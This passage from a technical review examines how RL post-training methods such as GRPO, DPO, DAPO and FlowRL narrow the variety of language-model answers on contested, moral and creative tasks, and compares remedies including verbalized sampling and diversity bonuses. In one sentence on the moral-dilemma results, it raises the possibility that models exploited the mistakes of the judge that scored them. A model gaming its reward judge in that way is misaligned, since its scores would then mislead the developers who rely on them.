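The explanation based on reward maximization also covers DPO, which is derived from the same objective as RLHF and has the same target distribution. The theory of that objective would therefore lead us to expect a loss of variety at the DPO stage, but such a loss isn't evidence about the effect of sampling in groups. DPO also doesn't always reduce useful variety. Ettinger and colleagues found that their DPO model chose tokens less randomly than the fine-tuned one but was more likely to solve a competition problem at least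 once in up to 32 attempts.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tracked their stances on 11 contested topics. At many points in training, they asked the models 550 questions, five times each, and GPT-4o labelled each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning set the stances quickly. On immigration, one Llama model's share of neutral answers rose by 38 percentage points when it was trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT in which about 72 percent of the relevant examples were neutral. When it was trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset in which 67 percent of the relevant examples were supportive, the supportive share rose by 15 points and the neutral share hardly moved.

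Preference tuning on two standard datasets changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which is fair for most cases, though one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the small changes to the data, in which the preferred and rejected responses differed mostly in style and length and seldom in stance. To test this, they built 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive response was preferred, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points. PPO left it unchanged, probably because of its KL penalty, and a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts.

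These are average stances, so they don't directly measure how much a model's answers to the same question vary. A topic could show an even balance of support and opposition even if the model answered each question the same way every time. The experiment does show why the content of the reward matters. If a judge scores style and ignores stance, the reward does little to push the model toward either side. A judge that prefers one side adds the kind of signal that shifted the DPO model's stances, and a GRPO run without a KL penalty lacks the constraint that probably kept the PPO model's stances from shifting.

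### Why small losses during RL don't show that RL is harmless

Karouzos and colleagues describe the RL in Olmo 3 as using verifiable rewards, but an LLM judge scored the general chat prompts. Ettinger and colleagues give the numbers:

| Version | All RL prompts | Scored by a judge | Judged without a reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 104,869 | 21,387 (20%) | about 7,100 (7%) |
| Instruct | 171,950 | 49,950 (29%) | about 18,800 (11%) |

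The last column is inferred from the sources of the chat prompts. Two of the three sources came with reference answers, which the judge could compare with the model's response. The third, WildChat, is the one that includes political debates, and it apparently had no reference answers. At most about a tenth of the prompts therefore tested the kind of subjective reward this report covers.

The training settings were also relatively mild, since the Olmo team didn't divide advantages by the standard deviation. Mixing the domains weakened the optimization pressure further. When the team trained on general chat alone, the reward rose higher than in the mixed run, and they suggest that mixing reduces over-optimization.

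A loss that is small relative to the base model's diversity can also be a large share of the diversity left when RL began. Instruct had 39 percent of the base model's diversity at that point, and RL removed 5 percentage points, or about 13 percent of what remained. RL removed 45 percent of the remaining diversity on GSM8K and 27 percent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It removed 10 percent on creative writing and only 6 percent on PRISM, so RL clearly wasn't the main cause of this model's narrowing on contested topics. But if a model already gives nearly the same answer every time, its groups of samples contain few alternatives for RL to suppress.

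Reinforcement learning may have indirectly caused part of the 62 percent loss of variety during supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1, one of Think's two teachers, acquired its reasoning through RL, and a student that imitates it also learns any narrowness that RL produced. The Olmo study did not measure the teachers' diversity, so how much of the loss began with RL is unknown.

RL-Zero avoids these problems because it starts from a model with its variety intact, and its 93 percent is the best evidence in RL's favour. However, most of the RL-Zero models changed little in any respect. Their accuracy on GSM8K was between 50 and 61 percent, compared with 56 for the base model, and a judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. One coding model improved greatly, from 1.6 to 66.5 percent on HumanEval. The mean distance among its correct programs was 0.071, compared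 with 0.123 for the base model, although the base model's figure is based on few programs.

The average also hides a large drop on Alpaca's open-ended instructions, where three of the six RL-Zero models lost 44 to 51 percent of the base model's mean distance. The model trained on general prompts lost the most, but its answers also improved the most, beating the base model's 77 percent of the time. Its Vendi score fell only from 2.2 to 2.0. The base model's answers may have formed two distant groups, one of them malformed, in which case RL mostly removed bad answers. That explanation fits the model trained on instruction-following less well, because it lost 45 percent of the distance and its answers beat the base model's only 33 percent of the time.

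## Experiments with group-sampled training on judged tasks

Reinforcement learning only slightly reduced the variety of the Olmo 3 models' responses, but most of the rewards came from answer keys and test cases. Some experiments with judged rewards show much larger reductions. These experiments rarely show whether comparing responses within a group is the cause, because any method that maximizes a judge's score should make a model's responses less varied.

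When a judge scores each response on its own, subtracting the group's average doesn't change which answers training favors, so any effect of group sampling on diversity would have to come from something else, such as dividing by the standard deviation or the small number of samples. To detect such an effect, researchers would need to keep the starting model and the reward fixed, change only how training compares responses, and measure the range of answers. Of the experiments on judged tasks described here, only one, on role-play, comes close to this design.

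### PPO and GRPO in role-play

Cao and colleagues trained three small Qwen models to play characters. As baselines for their own method, they ran PPO and GRPO with the same judge prompt. Under this prompt, the judge gave each response a whole-number score from 0 to 5, based on whether it stayed in character, did what the user asked and was concise. The runs lasted 400 steps, with a group size of eight. The KL coefficient β was 0.001, so the KL penalty hardly constrained the models. The researchers measured variety by embedding the responses and counting the resulting clusters.

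| Model | Clusters before RL | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 3.28 | 1.54 | 1.98 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 4.08 | 1.97 | 2.39 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 3.53 | 1.60 | 1.39 |

PPO makes no group comparison but still removed 52 to 55 percent of the clusters, so a large loss doesn't require such a comparison. GRPO removed about 40 percent in the two larger models and 61 percent in the smallest. The smallest model may differ from the larger two, since GRPO also cut its variety of two-word sequences from 0.60 to 0.20, while PPO left it at 0.47. But Cao and colleagues give only one figure for each combination of model and algorithm, with no error bars, so the differences between the two algorithms could be due to chance.

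Some of the missing answers were probably out of character. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the score for matching the character's style rose from 3.2 to 4.8 under both methods. But a separate score for whether the content was reasonable fell in both larger models, so training did more than remove bad answers.

In one example, the user asks a GRPO-trained model playing an emperor which behaviour counts as immoral. Two of its three answers list embezzling public property, deceiving relatives and looking down on the weak. The third replaces the last item with killing the innocent.

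Replacing the judge's scores with pairwise verdicts did not increase diversity. When Cao and colleagues tried this without their diversity bonus, the 3-billion-parameter model produced 1.84 clusters, slightly fewer than with ordinary GRPO.

### Moral dilemmas

Zhang and colleagues tested more algorithms in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on moral dilemmas, using the rubric reward and the small trained judge described earlier. They expected an algorithm that preserves variety to do better than ones that only maximize reward, because a dilemma can have several defensible answers.

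Their variety-preserving algorithm was FlowRL. Instead of looking for the best answer, it aims for a mix in which an answer's probability grows with its reward. As Zhang and colleagues write it, training minimizes

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(y)\ \Big\|\ \frac{e^{\gamma r(y)}}{Z}\right)$$

The weight γ controls how much the reward counts. The system learns to estimate the normalizing constant *Z* for each prompt. In the earlier medical dilemma, an answer about the patient's wishes earned 0.6 and one about the family's earned 0.4. If these were the only two answers, their target probabilities would be 55 and 45 percent with γ at 1. With γ at 15, they would be 95 and 5 percent, so matching a distribution doesn't guarantee much variety.

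Expanding the KL divergence shows that FlowRL is closer to reward maximization than its description suggests. Minimizing it is the same as maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] + \frac{1}{\gamma} H(\pi)$$

where *H* is the entropy of the policy's responses. This is the expected reward plus an entropy bonus. The main difference from RLHF is in the treatment of equally good answers. RLHF's target keeps their original ratio, while FlowRL's makes them equally common.

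The other four algorithms that Zhang and colleagues used maximize reward. They are PPO, GRPO, DAPO, and REINFORCE++, which normalizes advantages globally instead of within each group. *REI* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes DAPO's changes to GRPO. DAPO raises the upper clipping limit, so an unlikely token with a positive advantage can gain more probability in one update. With a limit of 0.28 instead of 0.2, a token at 1 percent could rise to 1.28 percent instead of 1.2 before clipping stops it. DAPO also skips groups in which every response has the same score, averages the loss over tokens, and adjusts the reward for overlong responses.

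The table shows the average rubric score over eight samples on MoReBench. This benchmark has one set of everyday dilemmas and another that calls for reasoning within a particular ethical theory.

| Method | Qwen, everyday | Qwen, theory | Llama, everyday | Llama, theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| PPO | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| GRPO | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
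| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

DAPO scored highest in every column, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that alignment doesn't necessarily need algorithms that preserve diversity. But FlowRL also beat plain GRPO in every column. DAPO and GRPO both maximize reward within groups, yet their scores differ more than those of FlowRL and GRPO, so the ranking may depend more on details such as clipping and sampling than on whether an algorithm promotes diversity. A fairer test would combine FlowRL's objective with DAPO's other changes.

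The scores also don't measure how varied the answers were. If every answer scored 0.7, a policy that always gave the same recommendation would have the same average as one that alternated between two opposed recommendations. Zhang and colleagues report neither a diversity score nor the group size. PPO and GRPO were trained with the same reward here, as in the role-play study, but this comparison shows only that they reached similar scores. The scores appear to come from the same small judge that supplied the reward, so part of every gain may come from exploiting the judge's mistakes.

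### Whether good moral answers cluster

Zhang and colleagues explain their result by arguing that good moral answers are more alike than good mathematical ones. They embedded 500 high-reward responses per question and plotted them with t-SNE, which arranges embeddings in two dimensions. In all six plots they show, the mathematical responses formed several distinct clusters and the moral ones gathered around a single region. However, six plots are a small sample, and the spacing and size of clusters on a t-SNE plot can be misleading because the method is designed to keep near neighbours together.

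The larger problem is that the two rewards measure different things. A mathematics checker checks only the final answer, so two unrelated methods can both earn full marks. The moral rubric gives credit for the considerations and trade-offs in the reasoning. If a rubric has ten equally weighted items and no penalties, two answers that score 0.9 each satisfy nine items and must share at least eight, while two answers that score 0.5 might share none. High-scoring answers would therefore resemble each other even if people accepted many other ways of reasoning about the dilemma.

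The rubrics allow different conclusions, but a recommendation takes up little of a long answer and may have little influence on its embedding. Comparing the stances of the 500 responses would show whether the conclusions clustered too. Another test would be to have people with different moral views pick the answers they accept, then measure how varied those answers are. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to the "current reward construction" and say that diversity depends closely on how researchers define the reward. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a model can do well on this rubric without giving varied answers.

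Their case study suggests that the conclusions were also similar. In the scenario, a brand has given a fashion blogger an unreleased dress and offers career opportunities in exchange for a positive review, but the dress is poor. Zhang and colleagues show two responses each from DAPO, REINFORCE++ and FlowRL. All six describe the situation, list the pros and cons of two options, and recommend an honest but constructive review along with a private word to the brand. FlowRL's two responses differ from each other no more than the other methods' pairs do. The case study includes no responses from the untrained models, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning produced this uniformity or the models already had it.

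### Varied wording, fewer kinds of idea

Zou and colleagues trained models to propose the next change to a software system, such as a new optimizer or a different attention mechanism, and measured the range of ideas. Whether a change works is a matter of fact, but many different changes can work. The training reward came from a *verifier*, a model trained to predict which changes would work.

The most detailed results come from a public contest to train a small language model faster. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 79 past proposals, then applied GRPO. They tested the resulting model by generating eight proposals for each of 28 prompts and sorted the proposals into five families: system, optimizer, architecture, attention and loss function. Compared with the fine-tuned model, measures of wording changed by only 2 to 8 percent, while measures based on the families changed by 18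 to 29 percent.

They repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B on a much larger set of changes to a commercial recommender system. In each setting, every RL method started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same reward model.

| Training | Contest: largest family's share | Contest: families per eight ideas | Recommender: largest family's share | Recommender: families per eight ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
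| Fine-tuning only | 41.5% | 3.68 | 42.0% | 3.05 |
| GRPO | 62.1% | 3.00 | 50.0% | 2.54 |
| DAPO | 61.2% | 3.07 | 48.0% | 3.03 |
| Entropy bonus | 64.3% | 3.00 | 42.8% | 3.27 |
| SPOD | 33.5% | 3.79 | 34.1% | 3.32 |

DAPO barely reduced the concentration in the contest, so its high scores on moral dilemmas are no reason to expect varied answers. The entropy bonus helped with the recommender system but not in the contest. Entropy is measured over texts, so a model can increase it by rewording the same proposal. FlowRL's entropy term has the same weakness.

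Zou and colleagues also tested whether uneven training data explained the concentration, but reported that it stayed "qualitatively unchanged" after they rebalanced the families. Their method, SPOD, was more successful at reducing it. SPOD labels each proposal's family and lowers the reward of proposals from families that usually score well, except for the best proposal from each family in the group. Since SPOD still compares proposals within groups, its success suggests that differences in reward between families caused most of the concentration.

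In another experiment, Zou and colleagues added random noise to the verifier's scores. The most accurate version ranked pairs of proposals correctly 83 percent of the time, and after GRPO training with it, the largest family had a 62.5 percent share. The share was 58.8 percent when accuracy was 67 percent, and 49.1 percent when accuracy was 55 percent, barely better than guessing. They conclude that a better verifier makes the concentration worse. But noise also makes it harder for the policy to learn anything, so the model with the noisiest rewards may have changed less. Still, the result shows that making a judge more accurate won't necessarily restore variety.

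The top-ranked proposal belonged to a correct family on 9 of 23 labelled prompts after fine-tuning but on only 5 after GRPO, so these results don't suggest that the model was concentrating on better ideas. This is a small test, and the main contest results come from one random seed. In a third experiment, on changes to the Rust compiler, the largest family's share also rose, but by less, from 23.3 to 26.2 percent.

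### Larger groups

Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, trained Qwen3-8B on open-ended prompts with groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64, keeping the same reward formula. They then sampled 64 responses to each of 100 test prompts. Embedding distance and the Vendi score fell steadily as the groups grew. The number of distinct responses fell from 33.4 with groups of 8 to 24.5 with groups of 64, and quality fell from 77 to 69 out of 100. Before training, the model gave 18.1 distinct responses with a quality of 90.5.

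These results fit the prediction that larger groups concentrate answers more strongly when some score higher than others, and don't support the hope that including more rare answers in each group would be enough to preserve them. But the reward combined quality with bonuses for differing from the rest of the group and from the original model's responses. Only distance from the original model rose consistently with group size, so larger groups may have made the model better at earning that bonus by moving many of its responses in the same unusual direction. Groups of 64 also gave the model eight times as many training responses per prompt as groups of eight. To isolate the effect of group size, researchers would need to keep the total number of responses constant and score each one on its own. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* also varies group size in its training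 runs on GlobalOpinionQA and NoveltyBench, but there too each response's reward depends on the others in its group.

### Creative writing

In creative writing, researchers have mostly tried to make each story better. *POLARIS* (2026) applies GRPO to long stories, with a judge whose rubric penalizes predictability and cliché. The rubric might encourage more unusual plots, but a model could still score highly by repeating one unusual plot if the judge scores each story in isolation.

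*Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) rewards an 8-billion-parameter model for matching a chosen author's style. The researchers warn that training on only 50 plots can encourage repeated structures that score well, such as similar openings, though they present this as a limitation, not a measured result.

The starting model also affects diversity. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), GRPO with an explicit diversity reward raised the average diversity reward by 18.3 percent when it started from an instruction-tuned model. This was the smallest gain among the trained versions, which the researchers attribute to the starting model's limited variety.

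### Political and social opinions

Training on opinions often uses a reference answer, even when people disagree about the question. For example, *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) uses GRPO to train models to reproduce the stances of particular survey respondents or parties, so a narrower set of answers is part of the goal.

In *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with DPO. They fine-tuned models to reason from several social roles, then trained the same checkpoint with each method, using reference answers. On survey questions, their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a diversity score of 85.6 after fine-tuning, 61.2 after DPO and 87.5 after GRPO without a diversity bonus. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were 87.3, 81.0 and 89.4. The score combines features such as vocabulary and sentence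 structure within one chain of reasoning. It doesn't measure how many stances the model takes across samples, and the contest results show that varied wording can hide a narrower range of ideas.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the stances models take in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on survey questions that divide pairs of American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. In each training set, a chosen share of the examples gave one group's majority answer and the rest gave the other's. All the models started with supervised fine-tuning, and some then went through DPO, GRPO or both.

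When models answered directly, every sequence of methods amplified the training data's imbalance on the questions it covered. For example, if 70 percent of the examples took one group's side, the model sided with that group more than 70 percent of the time. The two sequences that ended in GRPO amplified the imbalance least. Liu and colleagues suggest that when most sampled answers choose the same option, their rewards hardly differ, so GRPO has little to learn from. Reasoning before answering also reduced the amplification. As in *Value Drifts*, the results concern overall balance, not the variety of answers to a single question.

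The same weak signal may make GRPO worse at restoring a lost balance. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 99 percent, then trained each one further on new mixtures of opinions. More supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture rebalanced every version. DPO needed a clear majority of opposing answers to correct the most one-sided versions. When the training sequence included GRPO, some versions didn't return to balance with any mixture. Supervised fine-tuning toward one group can create a very one-sided starting point. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that it left default answers to political questions 93 percent one-sided. If a model almost never chooses the opposing option, few groups will contain an example for GRPO to reinforce.

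## Whether prompting can recover the missing perspectives

A narrow range of default responses is less of a problem if users can still get the missing views by asking for them. Asking won't help as much if training has also weakened the model's ability to express those views.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer measure two losses separately. *Default collapse* means a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular one. *Steerability loss* means explicit instructions to take another perspective become less effective.

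### Training toward one side

Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions that express opposite poles of one of six cultural-value dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model toward each pole of each dimension, for a total of twelve runs per model. They kept 1,536 questions for testing, including every question about work or family.

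Each model took three tests. In the default test, the prompt named no perspective. In the steering test, it described one pole and told the model to answer accordingly. In the recognition test, it described a pole and asked which of the two actions matched it. A question counted as steerable or recognized only if the model chose correctly for both poles, so a model that always picked the same action would score zero.

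The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1. The default starts at 50 percent because each dimension has a run toward each pole.

| Stage | Picks the trained side by default | Steerable | Recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided supervised fine-tuning | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

Steerability had already fallen to 27 percent after 48 of more than 1,300 updates. It also fell on topics that were absent from training, and the final models were steerable on only about 1 percent of the work and family questions.

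However, users usually ask for a view in prose, and the models kept more of their ability to respond that way. An LLM judge scored free-form answers from 1 to 7, where 7 fully expresses the requested side and 4 is neutral. When the prompt asked for the side that training opposed, the score was 6.28 before training, 5.94 after 48 updates and 5.12 at the end. The final models could still argue for that side, though less fully, even when they would almost never select it from two options. In GPT-4.1 mini, this ability declined only at the last two checkpoints. The multiple-choice figure of 0.9 percent therefore overstates what a user would lose, but the multiple-choice test shows the decline earlier.

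### The KL penalty and disagreement among annotators

In other runs, Dierking and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 with a reward model and a KL penalty. At a KL weight β of 0.2, the models picked the trained side 52 percent of the time by default, hardly more than before training. The share rose to 69 percent at 0.05 and 90 percent at 0.02, and stayed between 86 and 96 percent for even weaker penalties. (The paper's β is the inverse of this weight, so a larger value there means a weaker penalty.) Multiple-choice steerability also fell faster when the penalty was weaker.

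Free-form steerability, by contrast, fell with longer training at every β, and the final score was lower at β = 0.1 (4.31) than at β = 0.001 (5.38). This may be because the penalty compared only the relative probabilities of the two answer options, so it did not constrain the rest of the model's behaviour. At β = 0.1, the final models put 13 percent of their probability on the two answer letters, compared with more than 90 percent before training. This suggests that training had changed much more than the choice between the options.

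A model with a narrow default can still be steerable. After DPO training, GPT-4.1 mini picked the trained side by default almost every time, whatever the penalty strength, but its steerability stayed above 80 percent with the strongest penalty and fell below 25 percent with the weakest. A developer who measured only default answers would have rated these models about the same.

The researchers also varied how many annotators took the trained side. With the weakest penalty, a 75 to 25 split shifted the default to 93 percent, as far as unanimous labels did, and a 55 to 45 split shifted it to 70 percent. The reward models fitted to the closer split gave the two answers almost equal scores, with a median gap of at most 0.01. GRPO's normalization would enlarge such small gaps, so a near-even split might limit the shift less in a group-sampled run.

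### Whether the ability is gone

A model can fail to follow an instruction because it can't tell which answer the requested view implies, or because it can tell but gives its trained answer anyway. Dierking and colleagues found that the models also failed to recognize the implied answer on most of the questions where steering failed. They then trained the collapsed Llama models on recognition questions alone. Steerability returned to 95 percent, while the models' default answers stayed mostly on the trained side (last row of the table). Free-form steerability also recovered, to 6.63, slightly above its level before training.

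This quick recovery suggests that one-sided training had made the other view hard to elicit but had not erased it, since a couple of hundred questions per dimension are unlikely to teach a model a cultural outlook from scratch. But the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so part of the recovery may come from practice on a closely related task. The free-form score also excludes malformed answers, which made up 13 percent of all answers and 79 percent in one run.

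A second experiment weakens the evidence for a link between recognition and steerability. It used 719 political questions from Pew surveys on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans had opposing majorities. Fine-tuning toward one group lowered steerability from 46 to 31 percent but raised recognition from 13 to 33 percent. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66 percent. However, this remedy requires retraining the model, so it doesn't help a user who can only change the prompt.

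### What carries over to group-sampled training

None of these runs sampled responses in groups. Even the reinforcement learning runs calculated the exact average reward over the two options, so they could not miss a rare answer. The training was also deliberately one-sided, with a few hundred questions that always favored the same side and no examples of following instructions to take the other side.

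The effect of sustained pressure toward one view carries over to GRPO, because a judge that consistently prefers one side applies the same kind of pressure. Nothing in the group comparison confines the effect to neutral prompts. The size of the loss doesn't carry over, because a typical post-training run includes many requests to write in a given voice or argue a given case, and a judge that scores whether the response did so would reward steerability directly.

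Finished models, whose training mixes many goals, show some loss. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 on tasks such as predicting one person's survey answers from that person's other answers. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary capability tests given in the same format, it lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24 comparisons.

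Some of the drops were small. On the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points, from about 42 percent. The task also differs from arguing for a named position, because the model has to infer the person's outlook from examples. Since Sorensen and colleagues tested only base and finished models, the results don't show which training stage caused the loss.

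### Asking for something different

A prompt can also ask for variety without naming a view. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the request for a metaphor, on 12 topics and 15 models. One told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Another told it to consider what most language models would write and then choose a different approach. Each rewording produced more diverse responses than the plain request in 80 to 92 percent of comparisons on embedding-based measures. Longer responses don't explain this, because the poet prompt had the largest gain and produced the shortest responses.

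It's less clear that the models produced more distinct ideas. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the responses that could be classified. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The labelling model also couldn't assign between 39 and 45 percent of responses to any idea, up from 20 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure quality, so some of the new metaphors may just be obscure.

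*Verbalized sampling* asks a model for several responses at once, each with its probability. For example, a prompt might request five short stories about a bear, sampled at random from the full range of possible stories. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the method, reason that a narrowed model gives the most typical reply to whatever the prompt requests. That reply is a single familiar joke when the prompt requests one joke, but it has to contain five jokes when the prompt requests five. They argue that asking for probabilities also brings the mix of responses closer to the one learned in pretraining.

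They tested the method on poems with Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model with a public checkpoint for each training stage. After DPO, ordinary prompting kept 23.8 percent of the base model's embedding diversity, and verbalized sampling kept 66.8 percent. They also asked people to rate pairs of responses from three prompting methods on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One response per request | List of responses | List with probabilities |
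|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all of the gain for jokes, while including the probabilities produced most of it for poems and stories.

Later studies found less benefit from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers, it covered 92.8 percent of the correct ones without probabilities and 87.2 percent with them. The probabilities slightly helped a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that plain lists often beat verbalized sampling on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Geng, Zhang and colleagues suggest that their results differ from earlier ones because they tuned the length of the lists and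 drew up to 512 responses per prompt, while earlier tests drew roughly 8 to 32.

Asking for a list also puts the variety within each response, not necessarily across responses. A user who gets five answers at once sees some range of answers, but a thousand users who send the same prompt may all get the same five. Geng and colleagues address this by making the random choices outside the model. The model first names the decisions that will shape its answer. For the car ban, these might be whose interests to start from, which value to put first and what to recommend. The model lists options for the first decision, a random number generator picks one, and the model lists options for the next decision given that choice. After every decision is made, the model writes the answer.

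With 256 responses per prompt from Claude Opus 4.8, this method gave 7.1 times the Vendi diversity of ordinary sampling on open-ended chat requests, counting only responses of comparable quality. About 55 of its responses were as varied as 256 from list prompts. Models that were better at following instructions produced more varied responses this way, even though their ordinary responses were more alike. Evidently a model can name many options that it almost never produces by default.

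These results cover chat requests, stories, images and proteins, but Geng and colleagues didn't count stances on contested questions. Their method picks evenly among the listed options, so a view that almost nobody holds could appear as often as a popular one. That may be fine for choosing a story's setting, but on a political question it risks the false balance that a badly chosen Overton window produces.

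Prompting may also fail to recover some of the lost variety. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restored some layers of trained models to their pretrained values. On questions with many correct answers, the restored models gave more varied responses than the unmodified models, even when both were prompted with verbalized sampling.

### Temperature and suppressed reasoning

Raising the temperature seems simpler and makes unlikely tokens more likely, but a very rare stance can remain rare. A temperature of *T* raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/*T*. Suppose the first word of an answer decides which of two stances it takes, and the model chooses the rarer one 2 percent of the time. A temperature of 1.4 would raise that share to about 6 percent. If training had reduced the share to 0.04 percent, which GRPO can do to one of two framings when groups are very large, the same temperature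 would raise it to only about 0.4 percent.

A higher temperature would also make the rest of the answer worse, because it affects every token. If each of 500 tokens started with a 0.1 percent chance of being a mistake, the expected number of mistakes would rise from 0.5 to about 3.6. Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4 on poems and found that verbalized sampling balanced quality and diversity better than ordinary prompting did. Combining verbalized sampling with temperature changes improved the balance further. Geng and colleagues report that the commercial models they tested don't allow temperature changes in thinking mode.

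Karouzos and colleagues cite Verine and colleagues (2025), who found that adjusting the temperature can't recover the diversity lost in training. Making the Olmo 3 Think models skip their reasoning recovered almost no diversity on contested questions and lowered accuracy on mathematics by 18 to 32 percent. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss can't be repaired "at inference time alone", meaning without retraining.

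That conclusion appears to contradict the prompting results, but the experiments tested different things. Changing the temperature or skipping the reasoning leaves the request the same, so the model still gives its usual answer. Asking for a list or an unusual approach changes which answer is usual. Karouzos and colleagues didn't test prompts of that kind, so their results show that the model's default range of answers is narrow, but not whether a different request would produce other views. *Artificial Hivemind* bases its call for changes to training on tests of min-p sampling, which also leaves the request the same. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in the human ratings collected by min-p's developers, the method was no better than ordinary sampling at increasing diversity.

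*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, an earlier study of book reviews and code, found instead that changing the prompts wasn't enough. The results may differ partly because the standards of success differ, since a prompt can raise diversity substantially and still fall short of the variety in human writing. Models and prompts have also changed since then.

### Asking for an unfamiliar view

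Users can only ask for a perspective they know exists. Someone who has only thought of the car ban in terms of air quality won't think to ask how it would affect disabled residents. If the default answer leaves this out, nothing in it shows that anything is missing. Users who already know the debate therefore benefit most from steerability.

Asking for "five different views" requires less knowledge, but the user still has to suspect that one answer isn't enough, and the model decides which five to include. Asking again may not help much either. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* considers people on a long search who are still learning what they want, and reports that other methods for increasing diversity start to produce repetitive answers well before these users know enough to choose.

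Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a provider could reword prompts automatically, so users wouldn't have to ask for several views. The provider would then have to decide which requests call for them, and the model would have to supply views that the user never named. Steering tests don't measure this, because they state the perspective in the prompt. Dierking and colleagues note that a deployed model usually has to work out for itself which principle applies.

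## Diversity bonuses, and how the group average weakens them

Prompting doesn't change a model's default answers, so changing them requires changing the training. The simplest change is to add a *diversity bonus*, which is extra reward for a response that differs from the others in its group. GRPO already samples a group of responses for every prompt, so the developer only has to add a way to measure how different two responses are.

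However, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward before it updates the model, and this subtraction cancels more than half of a typical bonus. In groups of two, it can cancel the whole bonus.

### DARLING: quality times difference

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* introduces a method called DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning). The policy writes a group of responses, and a reward model gives each one a quality score, $q_i$. A classifier then compares every pair of responses and decides whether they say essentially the same thing. A response's diversity, $d_i$, is the share of the other responses that differ from it, and its reward is

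$$r_i = q_i \times d_i$$

The paper's example is a group of four jokes about programming, two of which play on the double meaning of "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the three other jokes, so its diversity is 2/3. The other two jokes each have a diversity of 1. With some invented quality scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Joke | Quality | Diversity | Reward | Advantage from quality alone | Advantage with the bonus |
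|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug joke | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| Bug joke | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| Third joke | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.15 |
| Fourth joke | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

With the bonus, training reinforces the third joke instead of the bug joke, because the third joke is nearly as good and appears only once. Multiplying the two scores also keeps the reward for unusual nonsense low, since its quality score is close to zero. Adding the scores worked almost as well in the paper's tests, but the researchers first had to put them on the same scale.

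They trained two Llama models on 10,000 real chat prompts, with groups of eight responses and a KL coefficient β of 0.001. The table shows the number of distinct answers out of ten on NoveltyBench. It also shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's responses to a reference model's on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness that corrects for response length.

| Model | Training | Distinct answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
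|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | None | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| | GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| | DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | None | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| | GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| | DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

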